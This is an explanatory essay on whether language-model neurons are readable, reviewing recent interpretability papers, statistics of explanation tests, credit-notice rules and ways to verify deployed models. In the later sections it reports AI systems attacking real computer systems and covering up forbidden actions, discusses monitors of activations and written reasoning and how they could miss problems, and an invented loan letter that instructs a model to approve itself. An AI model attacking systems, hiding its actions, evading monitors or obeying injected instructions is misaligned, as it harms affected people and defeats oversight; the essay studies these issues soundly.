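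*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite result for AlexNet, another image classifier. Explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could blame its architecture too. But that would limit the claim to newer designs, and even in those, some other set of directions might be easier to read than neurons.

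### Ninety percent of what?

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

Poles exist because neurons in recent models differ from the ReLU neurons in the original transformer. If $h$ is the hidden state, and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, the activation is

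$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open, the neuron either adds its output pattern or subtracts it. Each sign is a pole. A neuron that responds to cooking at one pole and tax law at the other counts as two clean poles. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those may need two descriptions.

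Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages are rough. They depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, on the neuron's depth in the network, and on whether, for instance, the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. The activation threshold matters because a neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but these samples were small. He included an overall number because early reviewers wanted a reference point, and he warns readers not to rely on it too heavily.

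So the 90 percent should not be compared directly with earlier figures. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and definitions have all changed since then.

A larger problem is that people are good at finding connections. If an auditor can count two jobs as related because both involve a V shape, it is hard to see what would count as unrelated. The audit therefore needs a shuffled control, in which judges see pairs of jobs from the same neuron mixed with pairs from different neurons, without knowing which are which. If they called 90 percent of the real pairs related and 15 percent of the shuffled ones, recursive generalization would have strong support. If they called 70 percent of the shuffled pairs related,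 most of the apparent order would be due to the judges' tendency to find connections.

A second test uses checkpoints from training. Given what a neuron responds to early on, someone could try to pick what it will respond to next from a list of real and false candidates. Their picks should be much better than chance if the neuron develops by recursive generalization, but no better than chance if its responses are packed together arbitrarily.

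### What the November paper measured

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces much of this judgment with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. A researcher can therefore ignore most of the neurons when explaining any one prediction, provided the explanation doesn't need the small amount of accuracy lost. The removed neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92 percent of the neurons are useless.

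A 2.9 percent rise in loss may not be so small. If the original loss is 2.0, the rise brings it to 2.058. On the invented scaling curve used earlier to judge sparse autoencoders, a model trained with about a third of the compute would have the same loss.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by function into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic. Modes define a neuron's function better than a list of texts that activate it, because they depend on how the network uses the neuron.

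The paper compares neurons with random directions, each a weighted mixture of many neurons chosen without looking at what any of them does. This baseline is essential because if the same methods also found one dominant mode for most random directions, the result would be little evidence about neurons in particular. The gap between neurons and random directions therefore matters more than the share of neurons with one mode. A network with random weights would be a useful second control, as it was for Heap and colleagues.

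AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activations token by token. For strong activations, putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
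- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is impressive because a vague description would rarely lead to such text. It shows that the description contains a sufficient trigger, but the description may leave out others.

The 73 percent is a share of the most that any simulation could recover, so readers need to know that maximum to interpret it. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of that. Recovering 73 percent of 0.08 undoes 0.058, or 58 percent of the whole effect. The figure also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, so this is a sensible place to start, but some influence remains outside the range where the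 descriptions work best.

### Why 95 percent accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

An accuracy of 95 percent is less useful for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the judge catches 95 percent of the passages in which a neuron fires (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95 percent of those in which it doesn't (its specificity). If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 passages give these results:

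| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 5 | 94,905 |

The judge predicts firing 5,090 times and is right 95 times. As a formula,

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{predicted}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

So less than 2 percent of the predicted firings are real. A test with equal numbers of firing and random passages would hide this, because 95 percent of the judge's positive predictions would be correct. A judge that always predicted "no firing" would be 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary text.

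The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal, and they may not be. A judge that catches 90 percent of firings and never raises a false alarm also scores 95 percent on an evenly split test, and all its predicted firings are real. Goodfire's descriptions could fall between these two cases or outside them, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't show what share of predicted firings are real. For at least half of them to be real at this base rate, the judge can raise at most about one false alarm per 1,000 random passages. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 random passages without a false alarm.

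Random text also makes an easy comparison. A description that says "Colorado" will do well against random passages even if the neuron also responds to Utah and Wyoming, since few random passages mention any of these states. A tester should therefore add near misses, such as passages about neighboring states. Rare modes are even harder to detect, such as the tornado mode that Tigges and colleagues describe in a Colorado neuron. If tornadoes made up 1 percent of its firings, a description that left them out would lose at most one percentage point of sensitivity.

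How much this matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know what a firing neuron is for can tolerate false alarms, but a company searching millions of conversations for a rare and dangerous concept can't. The exception is if the company uses the description only to choose which neuron to watch, then reads that neuron's recorded activations. It wouldn't have to predict when the neuron fires, but someone would still need to check how often it fires on something other than the concept.

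### Twenty-three more models

The sparsity result came from a single model. At the end of November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), tested how well the result generalizes across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense models, which have no router and use every neuron on every token. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

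In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The other families showed the same pattern:

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
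| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one second per neuron, a reader would need more than three days to get through the 286,000 neurons behind one token. This count matters more to the reader than the share, which makes large models look easier to explain.

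The comparison is somewhat biased against large models because they have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. If the small model's loss is 3.5 and the large one's is 2.5, the limits on the rise are about 0.10 and 0.07. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire may also keep some that have little effect on the output. Neither problem seems likely to account for a twentyfold increase.

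inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons count. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Once those neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8 percent implied by their headline figure. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the limit.

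Part of the cleanness may also come from the router. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly cooking words will look like a cooking neuron, whatever it would do with other words. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering program, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

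The post's title claims more than its experiments show. The experiments measure how many neurons a model needs, not whether people can read them. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if every one had a clear meaning. inneratom-ai has not tested Cammarata's 90 percent figure but plans to do so with a labeling study.

### Small circuits for single behaviors

Predicting all kinds of text takes many neurons, but a single behavior may take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce argued this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), almost a year before Cammarata's essay. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

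Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders measured the wrong activations, because they used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed all the neurons together. When they used the activations before that matrix, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution, replacing integrated gradients, which need several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models, with RelP. RelP needs one backward pass through a version of the model whose nonlinear steps are replaced with linear approximations. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the choice of verb almost perfectly, which matched the circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. They ran the final test on the original model, so the approximation affected only which neurons they chose.

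They then repeated the test in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

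This is good evidence that some neurons have clear, controllable roles, but weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons in that circuit. Picking neurons because their descriptions are meaningful guarantees that the selected ones will be readable. One of the six groups, "state", also never changed the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

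The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. Matching verbs to subjects, such as choosing between "is" and "are", is among the simplest tasks in grammar. Yet the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons for this task to preserve just over 80 percent of the behavior.

### Superposition after the essay

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more, because every layer writes to the same list of numbers. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points out that one method of splitting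 up a model's weights found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. If the neurons stored many extra features, the method should have found more components than neurons, unless it misses rare ones.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellows program, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

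Whether a neuron counts as readable can depend on the definition. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron has one job if judged by its output, but two unrelated ones if judged by its inputs. The label "John" is enough for someone trying to predict the next word, but it doesn't show whether the model is working on the Bible or on breaking into an account.

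A direct test for superposition in neurons would look for the kind of circuit that Cammarata says the dog neurons never formed, in which a later layer reads a feature from a combination of neurons that each mainly do something else. Erasing only that combination should damage the feature and leave the neurons' main functions intact. A few solid examples in a large language model would show that superposition occurs in its neurons. Repeated searches that found none would support Cammarata's view, but only if the same search could find superposition in toy networks known to have it.

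### Readable neurons and an understood network

Three prominent researchers objected to the essay within days. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, since the essay was explicitly a working hypothesis. The November paper partly answers that objection with ablations and predictions, though the 90 percent figure still rests on preliminary audits. His second objection is harder to answer, because someone who can read each neuron still has to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together.

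According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings, and objects that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90 percent because the two measure different things. Hilton's colleagues can read some of the neurons in their 432-weight network but still can't use this to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy. By their standard, readable neurons are only a beginning. Both figures need a definition, since there is no agreed unit for counting inner workings.

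Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far. A small update makes sense for anyone who already knew Transluce's results, but a larger one seems justified for people who had dismissed neurons because of the cat-and-car example.

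Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the finding is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. On that reading, he and his critics disagree more about how much of the remaining work readable neurons would save than about the evidence.

Separate experiments could settle the two questions. To test whether neurons are readable, an outsider would draw neurons at random from several models and fix the threshold for weak activations in advance. People would use each neuron's description to predict when it fires, both in ordinary text, with firings at their natural frequency, and in near misses. They would repeat the task with shuffled descriptions, random directions, sparse autoencoder features and neurons from an untrained network. Cammarata's claim would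 hold up if people predicted the neurons' firings clearly better than those of the random controls and about as well as those of the sparse autoencoder features. If they could predict only the strongest firings, the claim would need to be limited to those.

To show that a network is understood, the descriptions must pass a harder test, in which they replace all the neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues simulated activations to repair the damage from ablating individual neurons. A tester could instead use the descriptions to simulate every neuron in one layer, then in all layers, and measure how much the loss rises. Small errors in one layer would change the input to the next. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders preserved the most likely token on only half the test prompts, and short English descriptions would probably do worse. Even if the loss didn't rise at all, attention would remain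 unexplained, because these neurons are all in the MLPs.

The remaining test is whether neurons reveal something nobody knew, or at least, as testingthewaters proposed, more than the prompt does. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* provides some early evidence of usefulness. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. The auditing method compared each neuron with its counterpart in the model before the extra training. An auditor looking for a problem that arose during the original training would have no earlier, clean model for comparison.

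## Deciding what a tested claim can be used for

The evidence on Steerling-8B and on ordinary neurons is mixed, and most careful tests will give mixed results. Calling a model "transparent" or "opaque" would leave out most of what the tester learned. A verdict is more useful if it covers one explanation of one version of a model, on specified inputs and within a specified tolerance.

### Writing the verdict

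A tester could fill in a template like this:

> On [inputs], [explanation] of [model version] predicted [outcome] to within [tolerance] in [share] of cases, compared with [share] for [control]. The explanation accounted for [coverage]. The test did not include [gaps]. The result supports [use] but no longer applies if [change].

Suppose an invented bank has a model that reads a loan application, including a letter from the applicant, and produces a risk score. A tool divides each score among 60 named concepts and a residual. The tester reports these results:

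| Part of the verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1, with exact copies of the weights and code on file |
| Inputs | 3,000 random applications for personal loans, all in English, from the first half of the year |
| Effect of switching off one concept | Tool is right to within 0.1 points in 96% of cases; always predicting no change is right in 40% |
| Effect of switching off two concepts together | Tool is right to within 0.1 points in 71% of cases |
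| Concept names | Readers predict whether a concept is active with 84% accuracy, or 52% with shuffled names |
| Coverage | Named concepts supply 90% of the score on average, but 62% for refused applicants |
| Model obeys an instruction in the letter, such as "approve this loan" | Never, in 3,000 applications |
| Gaps | Other languages, business loans, letters written to manipulate the score |

The bank could truthfully advertise the tool as "96 percent accurate", but this would mislead refused applicants, who most need an explanation and whose scores the tool explains worst. The tool is also often wrong when two concepts interact. Whether these errors matter depends on what the bank wants to use the tool for.

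### Finding bugs

Engineers looking for bugs can use a tool whose explanations are often wrong, as long as the explanations are easy to check. If the tool suggests ten causes for an error and each takes an hour to check, finding two correct ones may well justify the ten hours. The bank's engineers could already use their tool this way. If it attributes a strange refusal to "recent move", they can change the address and run the application again. The second run provides the evidence, so the tool only has to suggest what to try.

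Anthropic's interpretability team now does more work of this kind. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but over the past year it has shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of the update, says that investigators change the context, sample new responses, inspect activations and look for the components involved. AI agents have made some early progress in finding those components.

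Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

### Ruling out dangerous behavior

Wrongly clearing a model is worse than following a wrong lead, which wastes an hour, because nobody may notice the mistake until the model does harm. The bank's model never obeyed an instruction in a letter in 3,000 applications, but that only shows that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the bank handles 200,000 applications a year, that still allows up to 200 manipulated scores. The real number could be higher, because people who discover a trick will use it deliberately.

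Before giving an all-clear, the tester would need to try many letters written to manipulate the model. They would also need to examine the residual, because an instruction could change the score without activating any named concept.

An internal monitor can be useful even if it can't establish that nothing is wrong. Lindsey is concerned that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are both much better than their predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't consider such methods reliable enough to be the main line of defense, but Sina adds that they can catch problems other monitoring misses.

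Suppose a monitor that reads text catches 90 of 100 bad actions, and one that reads activations catches 40. If four of those 40 are among the ten that the text monitor missed, using both reduces the misses from ten to six. If all 40 are among the 90, the activation monitor adds nothing. A developer should therefore report how many of the text monitor's misses the activation monitor catches, along with its false alarms. At ten million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 unnecessary reviews daily.

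Anthropic has commercial reasons to speak well of its own tools, so its unwillingness to rely on them alone is fairly strong evidence that they are limited. A company that sells an internal monitor as a complete safeguard is claiming much more and needs better evidence.

### Giving reasons to a refused borrower

A refused borrower needs the right reasons for one decision, and an average over 3,000 applications can't guarantee that, but the bank can test each notice before sending it. If the notice lists high credit utilization, the bank can replace the borrower's figure with a reference value, run the application again and see how much the score falls.

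For a model with 20 factors, testing each factor and every pair takes 210 runs, which require little compute for most credit models. Testing pairs matters because, as Shanklin and colleagues describe, two factors may raise the score only in combination, or either one may be enough. The runs show how the model behaves, but the bank must still decide how to turn a joint effect into a short list of reasons.

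The bank also has to choose the reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input, although their method allows other choices. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant didn't qualify. Suppose an applicant has three years of credit history, as do applicants who barely qualify, while the favorable profile has 15. The short history may look like a main reason for refusal if the bank uses the favorable profile, but it makes no difference when the applicant is compared with people who barely qualified, so the applicant should work on something else.

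Shanklin and colleagues base this argument partly on the purposes of US refusal notices. The notices are supposed to help people correct errors or improve their applications, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. A lender that could give inaccurate reasons without consequences might list an innocent factor when the real one was the applicant's race.

### What laws and standards require

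US credit rules come close to requiring faithful explanations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of them, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids them to leave out a principal reason. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The Bureau also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

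But the rules don't require any one method for choosing the reasons, and two methods that the CFPB accepts can disagree. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for utilization. If people who barely passed average 35 for history and 40 for utilization, the applicant's larger shortfall is in history, by 15 points to 10. If all applicants average 38 and 54, the larger shortfall is in utilization, by 24 points to 18. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which isn't true of a model whose factors interact.

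In 2022, the CFPB clarified that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the underlying requirements still apply. A 2026 rule removed a test for unintentional discrimination from the same regulation but left the notice requirements in place.

The EU AI Act is less specific. According to Lan and colleagues, Article 13 requires AI systems to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Guidance on the Act acknowledges that the Act doesn't clearly establish how much transparency is enough.

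IEEE 7001, an engineering standard for autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. An assessor can use it to check, for example, whether a system offers an explanation of its latest action. The levels don't specify how closely that explanation must match the system's workings.

None of these rules includes an experiment that could show that an explanation is unfaithful. A lender could use an approved method and still give a borrower a misleading reason, so compliance is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

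### A proposal for continuous review

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a shared system for reviewing interpretability claims that might eventually help fill this gap. Journals review a paper before publication, but researchers often report failed replications and small corrections later, in forum posts and chat threads that few people find. On the proposed platform, researchers would attach these results to the claims they affect and use them to write and revise testing guidelines.

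The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If a claim about a circuit relied on a benchmark and someone found a flaw in the benchmark, the platform would warn everyone following the claim. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because readers of a paper currently have no easy way to learn that one of its assumptions has failed.

Lan and colleagues also outline an automatic grading system. A language model would extract a study's results, and a logic program would combine them into a score from 0 to 1 for a property such as whether a circuit is minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. Cutoffs between 0.95 and 0.60 would help turn the score into a grade from A to E. A grade for one narrow property could be informative, but a single grade for the bank's whole tool would hide the difference between its good results on single concepts and its poor coverage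 of refused applicants.

They also built a simpler checking tool. It gives a language model a written explanation of a circuit and a ten-item checklist, which includes necessity, sufficiency, tests on new data and comparisons with empty baselines. The model checks whether the text contains clear evidence for each item. In a toy example about the "Mary and John" circuit, the explanation met eight items. It failed the other two because it didn't include results from several random starts or cover other circuits that the search could have chosen when components tied.

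This could catch careless omissions, but the language model is given only the write-up. Researchers could pass the check by describing an experiment they ran badly, or by learning the checklist and using the expected words. One item is whether the text claims to have found a small circuit, but making that claim isn't evidence that it is true. Lan and colleagues give no error rate for the tool, so it is unclear how often experts would agree with it.

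A human audit can catch problems that a checklist could miss. In one invented example, a model flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions, and researchers use activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors reproduce the results and find that the prompts are sound, but they also notice that the study measured success only by the probability of "urgent".

Suppose "urgent" has a logit of 2 and "non-urgent" has a logit of 3, both before and after patching. If patching makes irrelevant words less likely, the probability of "urgent" could rise from 10 to 20 percent even though its logit is still 1 below that of "non-urgent". When the auditors compare the two logits, they find that several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, so they reject the study's central claim. The study's write-up could still easily satisfy a checklist item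 on causal tests, because it would describe real interventions.

Lan and colleagues say that passing an audit shouldn't count as proof of a sound study and that humans should make the final judgment on any automatic score. The platform is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that it depends on users it doesn't yet have.

### When a verdict lapses

A verdict covers only the version the tester examined, and developers change their models often. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes the weights and can change what a named concept responds to. In Steerling-8B, instruction tuning nearly doubled a measure of overlap between the named and unnamed concepts.

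Compression can cause similar problems. Developers store weights with fewer digits or delete small weights to make a model cheaper to run, then usually check that its average accuracy hasn't fallen. But a model can keep the same average accuracy while computing some answers differently or getting worse on a few rare inputs.

After either kind of change, the bank could start by rerunning the same 3,000 applications. If the tool's accuracy on single concepts fell from 96 to 90 percent, its errors would rise from 120 to 300, far more than chance would explain. If the developers had used those applications to adjust the model, the bank would still need to confirm a good result on new ones.

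A verdict can also stop applying when the weights haven't changed. If the bank lets the model look up applicants' employers online, the model will read web pages that weren't in the test. The test also wouldn't cover a new system prompt or applications in Spanish. The tester should test the new inputs separately and check that the old results hold with the new setup, but doesn't need to repeat every test.

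Training that rewards clean-looking explanations is harder to deal with, because rerunning the old test may not reveal the damage. If the bank rewarded its model whenever the tool produced a short, sensible list of concepts, the lists could look better while concept leakage got worse. The tester would then need a measure that the training didn't reward, such as a new test for leakage.

The same concern applies to written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a useful but possibly fragile way to monitor models, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Users may not hear about such changes, so a verdict should have an expiry date and a list of changes that would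 end it sooner.

### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

Even a current verdict is of little use if the provider runs a different model. Users can easily check this for a model they can download. The tester publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the weight files, and the user recalculates it and compares the two. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the hash. The tester should also publish hashes for the code, settings and explanation tool. Lan and colleagues recommend recording the exact checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and test data at the start of an audit.

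People who use a model through a website can't calculate its hash, but they can send it prompts and compare its answers with those the tester recorded. If a substitute model answers 3 percent of such prompts differently, 100 prompts have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one difference.

Servers can introduce small variations of their own, so the tester also needs to measure how often the genuine model gives different answers to the same prompt. The test prompts should be secret and look like ordinary requests. Otherwise, the provider could send them to the tested model and everything else to a cheaper one.

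Even if the deployed model gives the same answers as the tested one, its internals may differ, so the tested explanation might not apply to it. Better evidence requires the provider's cooperation. Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded. If the record includes a hash of the weights, users can compare it with a hash of the tested weights, though they have to trust the chipmaker and the system that produced the record. Alternatively, an outside auditor could inspect the provider's servers without warning and compare the weight files with the tested ones.
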